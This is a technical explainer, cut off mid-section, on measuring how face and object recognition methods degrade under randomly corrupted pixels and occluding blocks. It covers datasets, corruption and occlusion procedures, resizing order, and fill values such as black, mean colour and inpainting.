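# Testing image representations with randomly corrupted pixels and occluded blocks

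## What the tests measure and on which images

A damage test measures how accurately an image-recognition method works when part of each image is damaged. The experimenter damages a known share of every test image, either by overwriting pixels at random positions or by covering a block, then runs the method on the damaged images and repeats the test with a larger share. Plotting accuracy against the damaged share gives an accuracy curve. Face-recognition researchers ran many of the early tests, and later ones use neural networks that recognise everyday objects.

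In a typical test, from *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition* (2011), Wright, Ganesh and colleagues used photographs of 38 people in milder lighting as training images and photographs in harsher lighting as test images. They overwrote between 0% and 90% of the pixels in each test image, in steps of 10%. Sparse representation-based classification (SRC) identified every person correctly with up to 50% of the pixels overwritten. Its accuracy then fell to 99.3% at 60%, 90.7% at 70%, 37.5% at 80% and 7.1% at 90%. Random guessing would score 2.6%. An ordinary least-squares fit matched SRC's 100% on the undamaged images, but fell to 83.4% with half the pixels overwritten and 38.9% with 70% overwritten.

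*Robust Face Recognition via Block Sparse Bayesian Learning* (2013) gives more detail on a test with the same parts of the same image set. The test used 719 training images and 455 test images, and replaced each corrupted pixel with a grey value drawn uniformly between 0 and 255. The algorithms were not given the locations of the corrupted pixels. With about 450 test images, one extra mistake lowers the recognition rate by 0.2 percentage points, so the smallest gaps between such curves correspond to one or two images.

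### From pixels to a decision

A grey-scale image is a grid of brightness values. *Robust and Low-Rank Representation for Fast Face Identification with Occlusions* (Iliadis, Wang and colleagues, 2016) follows the usual practice of stacking the columns of the grid into one long vector. A face cropped to 192 × 168 pixels becomes a vector of 192 × 168 = 32,256 numbers. The test vector equals a clean vector plus an error vector, which is zero wherever the pixel is intact. The damage level, p, is the share of pixels that are not intact.

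Stacking the pixels into a list discards the information about which ones were neighbours. A method that uses only the list would return the same answers if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, so it cannot exploit the connectedness of the region a scarf covers. Iliadis and colleagues, following earlier work, argue that many robust methods perform poorly beyond 50% block occlusion because they treat the error at each pixel as independent of the errors at neighbouring pixels.

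A representation is the set of numbers that a method computes from an image and passes to a classifier, which turns them into a name or category. To compare representations rather than whole systems, researchers often freeze the representation and train a small classifier on it, usually a linear one, called a probe. With or without a probe, an accuracy curve measures the representation and classifier together. If accuracy falls sharply at 60% damage, the representation may have lost the person's identity, or it may still contain the identity in a form that a classifier trained on clean images can't use. A single curve can't distinguish between these explanations, but retraining the classifier on representations of damaged images would help.

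Four kinds of representation recur in this literature. The oldest of the four, sparse coding over training images, involves almost no learning. *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation* (Wright, Yang and colleagues, 2009) introduced SRC, which rebuilds a test image as a weighted sum of training images plus a sparse error that absorbs the damaged pixels. The weights, most of which are zero, are the representation, and the method picks the person whose training images leave the smallest remainder.

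Matrix factorisation sets all the images in a collection side by side as columns of one matrix and approximates that matrix by a dictionary of building blocks times a table of coefficients. Each image's column of coefficients is its representation. Robust principal component analysis, a close relative, splits the data matrix into a low-rank part, whose columns are all mixtures of a few basic images, and a sparse part that contains the damage. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe it as a forerunner of their own method in *Learning a Representation with the Block-Diagonal Structure for Pattern Classification*.

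A convolutional network passes the image through many layers of small filters, applying each filter with the same weights at every position. It learns these weights from labelled examples. The filters detect local patterns such as edges, which later layers combine. The representation is the output of the last layer before the classifier.

A vision transformer splits an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. The models in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) split an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16. An operation called self-attention then updates every token with information from all the others, in proportions that depend on the content of the image.

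Unlike SRC and robust principal component analysis, standard networks have no explicit term for damage, so any tolerance they show must come from their architecture and training.

### Lost, wrong and unfamiliar

A performance curve can fall for three reasons that are easy to confuse. First, the image may have lost necessary information. If half of a face is hidden, the other half may not be enough for any method to identify the person. Second, the image may contain false information. A random grey value is worse than a missing one because the method has to discount it without knowing where it is. Third, the image may be unlike those used in training. If no training image contained speckle or black squares, the representation can fail even when many pixels are intact.

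Naseer and colleagues blackened randomly chosen patches in images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With half of the patches black, the convolutional network ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the images correctly, no better than guessing. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, classified 70% correctly. The visible half was therefore enough to classify most of the images, so loss of information cannot explain why ResNet-50 fell to chance. The black patches themselves must have caused the errors, whether by creating false edges or because training had included nothing like them.

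An experimenter can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Giving the method a mask that marks the damaged pixels turns wrong values into missing ones, though the gaps still have to be filled with something. Adding damaged images to the training set removes much of the unfamiliarity. Iliadis and colleagues remark that identification becomes rather straightforward when the training images show the same type of occlusion as the test image, but that people collecting data can't count on this in practice, so they train only on clean faces.

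Yin and colleagues, by contrast, include occluded or corrupted images in the training set. In one of their experiments, each person's eight training photographs include one with sunglasses, and in their pixel test they overwrite pixels in both the training and test images. This addresses a legitimate but different question, so comparing their pixel-corruption curve with that of Wright and colleagues does not show which method is better, even though the axes have the same labels.

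### Random damage and chosen damage

In the tests described so far, the affected pixels are chosen at random. An adversary would choose the positions and values that most harm the particular method, and may need to change far fewer pixels.

Randomly scattered corruption is fairly mild because it usually leaves part of each facial feature intact. Suppose an eye fills 1,000 of the 32,256 pixels of a face. At p = 0.5, about 500 of the eye's pixels survive, and almost never fewer than 450. A block with the same total area can cover both eyes. Wright and colleagues found that SRC broke down near 60% damage when the bad pixels were scattered and near 30% when they formed a block. They connect the gap to the theory behind SRC, which suggests one limit for errors at random positions and a lower, worst-case limit for errors in any arrangement. A randomly placed block is not chosen to do the most harm,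 so the comparison shows only how much SRC's tolerance of 60% damage depended on the scattering.

Naseer and colleagues also tested a kind of damage between random and adversarial. They used a separate network to locate the main object in each picture, then blackened the patches that carried most of it. A tenth of the pixels can hold half of the foreground information, so blackening a small part of the image can cause a severe loss. This damage targets the object rather than the weak points of the network under test, so they ran adversarial attacks as a separate experiment. They were right to do so, because steady accuracy under random damage is not evidence of safety against an attacker.

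### The standard image sets

Extended Yale B is the usual choice for faces in changing light. UC San Diego's page *The Extended Yale Face Database B* lists 16,128 images of 28 people in 9 poses and 64 lighting conditions, which extend an older set of 10 people. Damage tests use only the frontal views. Yin and colleagues count 2,414 of these across all 38 people, with 59 to 64 per person. The 18 images missing from a full set of 2,432 are presumably among the files that UC San Diego reports as corrupted during acquisition. The test images were aligned and cropped by hand.

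The AR set contains real obstructions. NIST's *Biometric Database* lists more than 4,000 frontal images of 126 people, who sat for two sessions two weeks apart. According to Purdue University's *Specularity Database* page, each session was planned to include 13 pictures per person, three with sunglasses, three with a scarf, and the rest with varied expressions and lighting. That makes 3,276 still pictures. The photographers also recorded 30 short sequences of 25 frames, which would bring the total to 4,026 and probably explain the larger figure. Yin and colleagues estimate that sunglasses hide about 20% of the face, and Wright and colleagues report that scarves hide more than 40%. *VIPLFaceNet* (2016) describes AR as the benchmark for occlusion and Yale B as the one for lighting.

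ORL is smaller, with 400 images, ten each of 40 people. AT&T Laboratories Cambridge's *The Database of Faces* dates them to between April 1992 and April 1994. According to Idiap's *The AT&T Database of Faces*, the subjects are upright and face the camera against a dark, uniform background, though some put on glasses or change their expression between pictures. ImageNet's photographs show objects and animals in ordinary surroundings. Naseer and colleagues ran their tests on its validation set of 50,000 images.

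| Image set | Usual full size (pixels) | Numbers per image | Reduced sizes in use | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Yale B | 192 × 168 | 32,256 | 96 × 84 down to 12 × 10 | 2.6% |
| AR | 165 × 120 | 19,800 | 80 × 60, 66 × 48 | 1% (usual subset of 100 people) |
| ORL | 112 × 92 | 10,304 | 28 × 23, 16 × 16 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | none here | 0.1% |

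### Why small, aligned face sets came first

Money was part of the reason. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of more than 100 face datasets, describes how early researchers had to hire models and photographers, arrange the lighting and label the pictures by hand. US government agencies spent $6.5 million on FERET, which grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people and was the largest face dataset in 1996. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), with over 13,000 uncontrolled face pictures from the web, did not appear until 2007. DeepFace, the first face-recognition model trained with deep learning, followed in 2014 and used four million training images.

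The methods also needed images with consistent pose and alignment. SRC assumes that a new photograph of a person is roughly a weighted sum of earlier ones. This holds fairly well when only the lighting changes, but Wright and colleagues state that a turned head or a misaligned crop breaks it. Their unoptimised program needed 259 seconds for each AR test image at 165 × 120 pixels. At that speed, their 800 test images would take about two and a half days, and a curve with ten damage levels would take more than three weeks. Shrinking the images was an obvious way to reduce this time.

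But shrinking the images changes the result. At 50% pixel corruption, SRC scored 100% in Wright and colleagues' test. *Robust Face Recognition via Block Sparse Bayesian Learning* used the same parts of Extended Yale B but reduced the images to 12 × 10, and SRC scored 46.4%. The two implementations may differ in other ways too, but a drop is expected, because reducing an image after corrupting it blends bad pixels into good ones until hardly any value is clean. *Robust Face Recognition via Adaptive Sparse Representation* (2014) used ORL faces of 16 × 16 pixels, and at 40% corruption the best method reached only 78%, while every competitor scored 70% or below. A breakdown point, the damage level beyond which accuracy collapses, therefore depends on the image set and image size as well as the method.

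Success on posed faces also does not carry over to ordinary photographs. With five training images per person and no artificial damage, SRC identified 95.2% of ORL faces in Yin and colleagues' experiments, but 68.3% of faces from an aligned version of LFW. Some of that drop comes from having to choose among 158 people instead of 40. LFW's standard task, deciding whether two pictures show the same person, has since become easy for deep networks. Recent systems exceed 99.80% accuracy on it, according to *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?* (2024).

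The background is a more awkward problem for occlusion tests. In *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance of Face Recognition Methods*, Shamir (2008) cut a 20 × 20 square out of the bottom right corner of every ORL image. The square covers less than 4% of the picture and contains no face, only background and often a bit of clothing. Using these squares alone, a general-purpose image classifier identified the right person 79% of the time, averaged over 50 random splits into training and test images. A test on uncropped ORL pictures could therefore show high accuracy even with the entire face covered. Shamir recommends measuring accuracy on the background alone and subtracting the amount above chance from the reported accuracy. This correction is crude because many people identifiable from the background would also be recognisable from their faces. It is simpler to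 crop the images tightly to the face before adding any damage, and the standard Extended Yale B files are already cropped this way.

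## Generating corrupted pixels and occluding blocks

Damaging a cropped image takes a few lines of code, and most of them involve a choice that changes what a damage level of 30% means. Two teams can therefore run the same method on the same faces, plot their results against the damage level p, and still get different curves.

### Overwriting pixels

*Robust Face Recognition via Adaptive Sparse Representation* uses the standard form of pixel corruption, with uniform random replacement values. For a grey-scale image with values from 0 to 255, the procedure is:

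```
corrupt(image, p):
    N = number of pixels
    k = round(p * N)
    order = the N positions in random order
    noise = N random values, uniform from 0 to 255
    damaged = copy of image
    mask = N zeros
    for each position i among the first k in order:
        damaged[i] = noise[i]
        mask[i] = 1
    clip damaged to the range 0 to 255
    return damaged, mask
```

The mask also lets the experimenter check the damage afterwards.

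Clipping has no effect here because every replacement value is already in range. It matters when the experimenter adds noise to the original pixel value or writes in a value outside the range. *Truncated Cauchy Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) filled blocks with the value 550, in images whose maximum is 255, to simulate extreme outliers. Clipping would have reduced those blocks to 255, which is ordinary white. Without clipping, an 8-bit array that wraps around at 256 stores 550 as 38, a dark grey, so a curve labelled "white blocks" would show results for dark ones. Looking at a few damaged images is enough to catch this mistake.

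The code above damages exactly k pixels. Many software packages instead damage each pixel independently with probability p. For example, users of NV5 Geospatial Software's *NOISE HURL* function set a probability of replacement, which the company warns may differ from the percentage of pixels replaced. With this method, the number of damaged pixels in an N-pixel image has a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels, so p = 0.3 damages an average of 307 pixels, with a standard deviation of about 15 pixels, or 1.4 percentage points.

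These deviations mostly cancel over a test set. With 400 images, the average damage is typically off by less than 0.1 points, so coin flips hardly change the curve, though they can make a sharp drop slightly more gradual. The deviations matter more for very small images. On 12 × 10 faces, like the smallest in *Robust Face Recognition via Block Sparse Bayesian Learning*, the standard deviation at p = 0.3 would be 4.2 points, almost half the usual step between damage levels. An exact count is the safer default, but coin flips are simple and match statistical models in which errors at different pixels are independent.

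Drawing the k positions with replacement is a worse mistake, because some draws land on pixels that are already corrupted. The true share of corrupted pixels is then about 1 − e^(−p), which is 26% at a nominal 30% and 59% at a nominal 90%. This stretches the accuracy curve to the right. With this bug, Wright and colleagues would have seen SRC score close to 99% at a nominal 90% corruption, instead of 7.1%. *Add Noise To Binary Image*, a code example for the open-source image-analysis toolkit ITK, avoids the problem with a random iterator that never returns to the same pixel.

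A percentage in a results table may be the share of images damaged rather than the share of pixels. *Collaborative representation-based robust face recognition by discriminative low-rank representation* (2019), for example, uses "10%" and "20%" for the shares of images that received any damage. If 10% of the test images are damaged, a method that fails on all of them still keeps about 90% of its clean accuracy, unless damaged training images lower it further. Plotting that result at p = 0.1 would make a fragile method look robust.

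### Equal percentages, unequal damage

Salt-and-pepper noise sets each chosen pixel to pure white or pure black, usually with equal probability. This moves a mid-grey pixel by about 128 grey levels. Uniform replacement, which picks any value from 0 to 255 with equal probability, moves it by about 64 on average. The gap is wider for methods that minimise squared error, because the average squared shift is three times as large under salt-and-pepper noise as under uniform replacement.

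The two kinds of noise shift a pixel by more similar amounts on average as it gets darker or brighter than mid-grey. Salt-and-pepper noise shifts a pixel of any value v by v/2 + (255 − v)/2 = 127.5 on average, while the average shift for uniform replacement rises from 64 at mid-grey to 127.5 at pure black or white. But salt-and-pepper noise leaves a black pixel unchanged half the time, so in a face with deep shadows the share of pixels that change can be well below p. Comparing the damaged image with the original gives the true share.

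A larger shift is not always harder to handle, because extreme values are easy to spot. The factorisation method of Guan and colleagues, for example, gives zero weight to pixels with very large errors. Salt-and-pepper noise could therefore be harder than uniform noise for ordinary least squares but easier for a method that rejects outliers. Curves for the two kinds of noise need labels if they share the same axes, and it helps to report the average change in grey level next to p.

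The range of the noise also varies between experiments. Yin and colleagues drew replacement values between the minimum and maximum pixel value. If they took these limits from each image separately, a dim photograph received milder noise than a bright one at the same p.

Colour adds another ambiguity, since each pixel holds three numbers and the corruption rate can apply to whole pixels or to individual channels. Albumentations' *SaltAndPepper* function applies one mask to all three channels, so a damaged pixel turns white or black. Other programs treat the channels separately. Corrupting each channel independently with probability 0.3 affects 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the pixels, most of them in only one channel. To affect 30% of pixels, the rate per channel would have to be about 11%.

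Florida State University's *image noise* page describes corrupting channels separately as the more realistic choice, with a result like coloured confetti. A shared mask has the advantage of keeping the meaning of p the same in colour and grey images. The difference affects ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark that applies standard corruptions to ImageNet photographs. An adaptation of its code in YAMLE, a Python package, passes the whole colour array to the salt-and-pepper function of the library scikit-image, with amounts from 0.03 at the mildest severity to 0.27 at the harshest. Scikit-image's developers describe this amount as a proportion of image pixels in source code reproduced by Farmonaut. However, the function draws separately for every number in the array, so the harshest setting affects about 61% of pixels. Plotting that result at p = 0.27 beside a shared-mask curve will make the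 network look more fragile than it is.

How the damage is arranged can matter more than any of this. At p = 0.5, SRC scored 100% with scattered corrupted pixels but 65.3% with an occluding block.

### Placing a single block

A block needs a size and a position. Scaling both sides of the frame by √p gives a block of the right area that always fits:

```
occlude(image, p, fill, u, v):
    H, W = height and width of image
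    h = round(H * sqrt(p))
    w = round(W * sqrt(p))
    top  = floor(u * (H - h + 1))
    left = floor(v * (W - w + 1))
    damaged = copy of image
    mask = H x W zeros
    for each pixel in the h x w block starting at (top, left):
        damaged[pixel] = fill[pixel]
        mask[pixel] = 1
    return damaged, mask
```

Here u and v are random numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The fill, such as black or another photograph, also affects accuracy.

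Many experimenters prefer a square block, whose side is √(pHW). If the image isn't square, a large enough square block won't fit. Zhou, Wagner and colleagues (2009), in *Face Recognition With Contiguous Occlusion Using Markov Random Fields*, covered 10% to 90% of the area of 96 × 84 pixel face images with a picture of a baboon. A square with 90% of that area would be 85 pixels wide, one pixel more than the image's width, so their largest block must have had another shape if it covered 90%.

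Rounding a square's side to a whole number of pixels also shifts the damage level, especially in small images. Guan and colleagues shrank ORL faces to 32 × 32 pixels and covered parts of them with squares 10 to 22 pixels wide, which they describe as 10% to 50% damage. The smallest square covers 100 of the 1,024 pixels, or 9.8%, and the largest covers 484, or 47.3%. No square covers exactly half the image, since one 23 pixels wide would cover 51.7%.

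Such an error matters where accuracy falls steeply with occlusion. In Wright and colleagues' test, SRC fell from 90.3% to 65.3% between 40% and 50% block occlusion, or 2.5 percentage points of accuracy for each percentage point of area. At that rate, labelling 47.3% occlusion as 50% overstates a method's accuracy at 50% by almost 7 points. Plotting accuracy against the occluded area measured from the mask removes the error.

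Placing a block uniformly at random covers central pixels more often than pixels near the edges. Suppose a 16 × 16 block must lie entirely inside a 32 × 32 image. Its top edge can start at any of 17 rows and its left edge at any of 17 columns. A pixel at the centre is covered for 16 of the 17 starting rows and 16 of the 17 starting columns, so the block covers it with probability (16/17)² = 89%. A corner pixel is covered only when the block sits in that corner, which has probability (1/17)² = 0.35%. The average over all pixels is still 25%.

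The bias grows with the size of the block. Just above p = 0.25, each side of the block becomes longer than half the frame, so the block hides the centre of every image. A 22 × 22 block always hides the middle 12 × 12 pixels. In aligned faces, that region contains the nose and often part of the eyes, so the curve may drop faster than it would if the damage were spread evenly across the image.

A common alternative comes from cutout, a technique that covers part of each training image to make a network less dependent on any one region. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, choose the centre of the block uniformly over the image and allow part of the block to fall outside it. They found this critical to good performance in training, though keeping the whole block inside the image worked about as well if they applied it to only half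 of the images. This suggests that the network benefits from seeing some nearly intact images.

The overhang is a drawback for a test because the damaged area is no longer fixed. The average area falls to about p(1 − √p/4)². A nominal 25% becomes 19%, and a nominal 50% becomes 34%, so the curve again stretches to the right. Small blocks lose little area. *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) uses rectangles with sides of 5% to 15% of the image, which lose only about 5% of their area on average.

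A third option is to wrap the block around the image edges, so that any part extending past the right edge reappears on the left. This gives every pixel the same chance of being covered and keeps the covered area exact, but it sometimes splits the block into two or four pieces.

| Placement of a 16 × 16 block on a 32 × 32 image | Chance of covering a central pixel | Chance of covering a corner pixel | Average area covered |
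|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly inside the frame | 89% | 0.35% | 25% |
| Centre anywhere, overhang lost | 25% | 6–8% | 19% |
| Wrapping round the edges | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Keeping the block inside the frame is reasonable for most tests because the block stays whole and p stays exact. Since the mask records each position, the experimenter can also compare accuracy for central and outlying blocks. Position can also depend on the image's content. *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026) compares blocks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% placed at random, over the regions that matter most to a network's decision, or over those that matter least. It uses these blocks on training images, but the same comparison would work in a test.

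### Several blocks

Ten randomly placed blocks that each cover 5% of an image together cover about 40% of it on average, rather than 50%, because they overlap. Each block misses a given pixel with probability 0.95, so all ten miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. If every block must lie inside the frame, the blocks concentrate towards the centre and average coverage drops to about 37%. Adding up the block areas therefore overstates how much of the image is occluded, and the error grows with each occlusion level. A curve plotted against that total looks right at low levels but becomes too flat as occlusion increases.

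Zhou and colleagues avoided this by adding blocks at random positions until the total coverage reached the target. The last block can push coverage past the target unless the experimenter trims it, and larger blocks can exceed the target by more. On their 96 × 84 faces, a 32 × 32 pixel block covers 12.7% of the image and an 8 × 8 block covers 0.8%. Another solution is to divide the image into a grid and cover a fixed number of cells. This prevents overlap and gives an exact area, but for a vision transformer the result then depends on how the cells line up with its tokens.

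Covering the same area with a different number of blocks can change the results. Zhou and colleagues' method assumes that neighbouring pixels tend to be damaged or intact together, and a parameter sets the strength of that assumption. At 80% coverage and the strongest setting, the method identified 68.6% of faces behind 32 × 32 blocks but only 29.7% behind 8 × 8 blocks. At a moderate setting, it did slightly better with the small blocks, identifying 96.0% of faces compared with 92.7% for the large ones.

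### Before or after resizing, normalising and aligning

*Robust Face Recognition via Block Sparse Bayesian Learning* corrupts its images before shrinking them. *Fast Approximate L_infty Minimization* (2013) first shrinks Extended Yale B faces from 192 × 168 to 24 × 21 pixels, then covers 10% to 50% of each with a monkey's face.

When corrupted pixels are scattered, it can matter a great deal whether the image is corrupted before or after it is shrunk. Suppose shrinking averages each 8 × 8 square into one pixel. If 10% of the original pixels are corrupted, each square has a 0.9⁶⁴ = 0.1% chance of containing no bad pixel, so on average fewer than one of the 504 new pixels is clean. Corrupting 10% after shrinking leaves about 454 clean. SRC's type of error term suits a few large errors, as Wright and colleagues note, while least squares is the right choice for dense Gaussian noise, which the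 averaged errors resemble more closely. The order can therefore change which method scores highest as well as the scores themselves. If the program instead shrinks the image by keeping one pixel in 64, about 10% stay corrupted either way, so the resizing method needs to be reported too.

Blocks are much less sensitive. A square covering half of the 192 × 168 image mixes with intact pixels only along its edges, which affects 31 to 64 of the 504 pixels in the resized image.

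Damaging the image before resizing it is closer to what happens with a real scarf or a dirty lens, while damaging it afterward keeps p exact at the size the method receives. Either order is defensible, but a curve measured with one is a poor guide to results with the other.

The order of occlusion and normalisation also matters when normalisation uses statistics of the individual image. Suppose a face has an average brightness of 60 and a white block covers half of it. If the visible half also averages 60, the new mean is 157.5, and subtracting it shifts every intact pixel by an extra 97.5 grey levels. Adding the block after normalisation avoids this shift, but it uses a mean that nobody could compute from the occluded photograph, so the curve comes out too high. Networks often subtract a fixed mean for the whole dataset instead. The order then mainly determines whether a fill value of zero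 means black or the average colour.

Alignment tends to be the least noticeable reason that tests overstate a method's accuracy. Block tests usually use images that were aligned while the whole face was visible. In a separate test with real disguises, Zhou and colleagues had to align photographs that were already occluded, starting from feature points they marked by hand. The alignment still failed on some faces with sunglasses, and the method then misidentified them. Aligning images before damaging them makes sense for measuring the representation alone. Testing how a complete system would perform requires damaging the images before alignment, and accuracy should be expected to be lower.

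### Nested masks and stored images

Each damage level can use a fresh mask or a nested one, which keeps the damage from the previous level and adds more. With nested masks, the image at 40% is the image at 30% with another tenth of its pixels damaged, so the change in accuracy between levels reflects the added damage. With fresh masks, the change also depends on which pixels each mask happens to damage. Accuracy may rise slightly from 30% to 40% only because the second set of masks left more eyes undamaged.

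It is easy to nest the damage at each level inside the damage at the next. In the pixel procedure, the experimenter draws the order and the noise values once per image and corrupts a longer stretch of the order at each level. For coin flips, the experimenter can use a formula from the ITK documentation. Each pixel has a random number U between 0 and 1, and turns white if U < p/2 or black if U > 1 − p/2. If U stays fixed while p rises, every damaged pixel stays damaged and keeps its colour. In the block procedure, fixing u and v makes each larger block contain the smaller one.

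The drawback is that an unlucky draw affects every level. If the first block lands on an eye, that eye stays hidden throughout the series. Errors at neighbouring points of the curve are correlated, so the curve's smoothness is not evidence that it is precise. Repeating the whole series with new random numbers shows how much the curve varies.

Each image should normally have a different mask. The robustness-testing toolkit NRTK includes *SaltAndPepperNoisePerturber*, which has an option to reset the random-number generator after each image, so that every image of the same size gets the same mask. This makes runs repeatable, but in a set of aligned faces, a mask that covers the left eye in one image will cover it in all of them. Deriving a separate seed from each image's name is just as repeatable and gives the images different masks.

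All methods under comparison should receive identical damaged images, and the surest way to ensure this is to save the images and reuse them. ImageNet-C's instructions, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using the stored JPEG files rather than computing corruptions in memory, so that results are consistent. For tests that need an exact p, a lossless format such as PNG is better, because JPEG compresses pixels in 8 × 8 squares and spreads part of each corrupted pixel's error to neighbouring pixels.

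## Missing values and what to put in their place

An experimenter who damages an image can choose whether to give the method under test the mask, which marks the damaged pixels. A method that has the mask can treat those pixels as missing values and leave them out of its calculations. Otherwise they are gross errors, and the method has the harder task of finding them as well as recognising the image. Wright and colleagues did not give SRC the mask in their tests with overwritten pixels.

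Knowing the mask can make restoration much more accurate. *ROCOCO* (2026) describes a way to restore the hidden parts of thin, curved objects. Given the true mask, its generative model had an average colour error of about 11 levels out of 255 on the hidden pixels, compared with 17 for a plain network that redraws the whole image in one pass. A generative model that also had to work out which pixels to fill in did worse than the plain network.

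### A five-pixel example

Suppose a method represents every image as a multiple, a, of a single building block with five pixels, b = (1, 2, 2, 4, 5). An image with a = 20 has the pixel values x = (20, 40, 40, 80, 100). The fifth pixel goes missing, and the program stores a zero in its place.

An unmasked fit picks the a that minimises the squared error over all five pixels:

Σ (xᵢ − a bᵢ)², so a = Σ bᵢxᵢ / Σ bᵢ² = 500 / 50 = 10

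This is half the correct value, because the calculation treats the zero as a measurement. At a = 20, the total error is 10,000, all from the fifth pixel. At a = 10, every pixel is wrong, but the total error is only 5,000.

A masked fit uses the mask, m, which is 1 for a missing pixel and 0 for an intact one, to drop the fifth pixel from the sum:

Σ (1 − mᵢ)(xᵢ − a bᵢ)², so a = 500 / 25 = 20

Changing the fill value corrects the unmasked fit only if the new value happens to equal the missing pixel's true value, 100. With a fill value f, the fit gives a = 10 + f/10, so f = 100 gives the correct answer, 20. The average of the four visible pixels, 45, gives 14.5. White (255) gives 35.5, and the 550 that Guan and colleagues wrote into their blocks would give 65.

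A method without the mask can still find the right answer if it minimises absolute rather than squared errors and the damage is limited. The four intact pixels then pull a towards 20 with a combined weight of 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9, while the zero pixel pulls it towards 0 with a weight of 5, so a stays at 20. If the fourth pixel also becomes zero, the weights become 5 and 9, and a drops to 0. The masked fit still returns 20 from the three remaining pixels. Real images contain noise and need many coefficients, so a masked fit to them needs at least as many visible pixels as coefficients, and preferably far more.

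The same choice arises in matrix factorisation. *Log-based Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Data Representation* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard objective for the non-negative version as ‖X − UVᵀ‖², the squared error summed over every pixel of every image. X holds the images, U the building blocks and V the coefficients, and neither U nor V may contain negative values. Because this fit is unmasked, any black blocks in the training images influence the building blocks. The masked version multiplies each squared error by 1 − m, as in the example.

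For SRC and least squares, a masked fit means deleting the missing pixels from the test image and every training image, so no fill is needed. A standard convolutional network's filters slide over a complete grid, so the experimenter has to choose a fill.

### What each fill adds to the image

| Fill | What survives of the hidden region | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Nothing | A flat dark patch, usually with sharp edges |
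| Mean colour | Nothing | A flat patch, with weaker edges in most images |
| Noise | Nothing | Speckle, with strong contrast between neighbouring pixels |
| Blur | Coarse colours and layout | An out-of-focus region |
| Unrelated image | Nothing | Real edges and textures, perhaps a recognisable object |
| Inpainting | Whatever the surroundings imply | Plausible content, which may be evidence for a class |

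Black is a poor fill for missing pixels when some of the classes are black. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) covered the main object in ImageNet photographs. When the fill was black, ResNet-50 often labelled a prairie grouse as a black grouse. A black fill can also make accuracy too high, since a black silhouette of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. Using a rectangular block removes the silhouette, but the colour can still mislead the classifier.

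In some kinds of image, a value of zero does resemble missing content. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses zero for maps of semiconductor wafers, where it is the normal background value. The study ranked networks by how quickly their confidence fell as supposedly important pixels were removed, and the choice of replacement still affected the ranking. Swin-Tiny moved from the middle to the bottom when the removed pixels were blurred instead of set to zero.

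"Noise" can refer to very different fills. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose among seven fills in *Hide and Seek*. One draws random values around zero with a spread of 20 and clips them to the range 0 to 255. Half of the draws are negative and become pure black, and few of the others exceed 40, so the patch is nearly black with faint speckle. Uniform noise over the full range averages mid-grey and varies much more from pixel to pixel.

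An unrelated image, such as the baboon that Zhou and colleagues pasted over faces, has natural edges and textures. The baboon suits a face test because it isn't one of the possible answers. It would be a bad choice for an ImageNet test, because baboons are one of the 1,000 categories and a network that answered "baboon" would be partly right.

Inpainting has the opposite weakness, because it may restore what the experimenter meant to remove. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it to keep altered images similar to the training images. But Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if an experimenter covers a dog's snout, the inpainting model may draw another one. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Inpainting replaces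 both the hidden snow and the hidden dog with snow, which increases the evidence that the network uses. An accuracy curve for inpainted images therefore measures the inpainting model together with the recogniser.

Picard and colleagues also scored eleven fills on a version of ResNet-50. They measured how far the network's class scores fell as the fill replaced the image, and how far the altered images lay from the nearest training image in the network's own features. The fills that removed the most information also produced the images farthest from the training data. With most of the fills, the network still confidently predicted a class when the whole image was fill. To address this, they compute an image that brings the network's final features close to zero. That image differs from network to network, so it can't be used in a comparison where every method should receive the same damaged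 images.

### Zero can be black or grey

Programs usually normalise an image before passing it to the network, by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. Black then becomes −mean/standard deviation, as *Mask What Matters* (2026) states. With the usual ImageNet constants, that is about −2.12 for red, −2.04 for green and −1.80 for blue. Setting a pixel to zero therefore produces black before normalisation but the mean colour afterwards, which is a grey with the values 124, 116 and 104. Other programs, like the one in *ROCOCO*, rescale pixels to the range −1 to 1, where zero is a mid-grey of 127.5.

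Two papers that "set the missing pixels to zero" may have run different tests, because zero is black in raw pixel values but roughly grey after the mean is subtracted. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed random 16 × 16 patches from ImageNet images until nothing was left. ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all the amounts removed, was 18% with black patches and 24% with grey ones.

"Mean colour" is also ambiguous, since it can be the mean of the dataset or, as in *Mask What Matters*, the mean of the individual image. On a dimly lit face, a patch with the dataset's mean colour would look bright. Undoing the normalisation and looking at a few damaged images shows which fill a program uses.

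### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) investigated how much of a network's failure comes from the fill itself, an effect they call missingness bias. They took every fifth photograph from ImageNet's validation set, 10,000 in all, and removed 16 × 16 patches either at random, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. A patch's salience is how sensitive a ResNet-50's output is to it.

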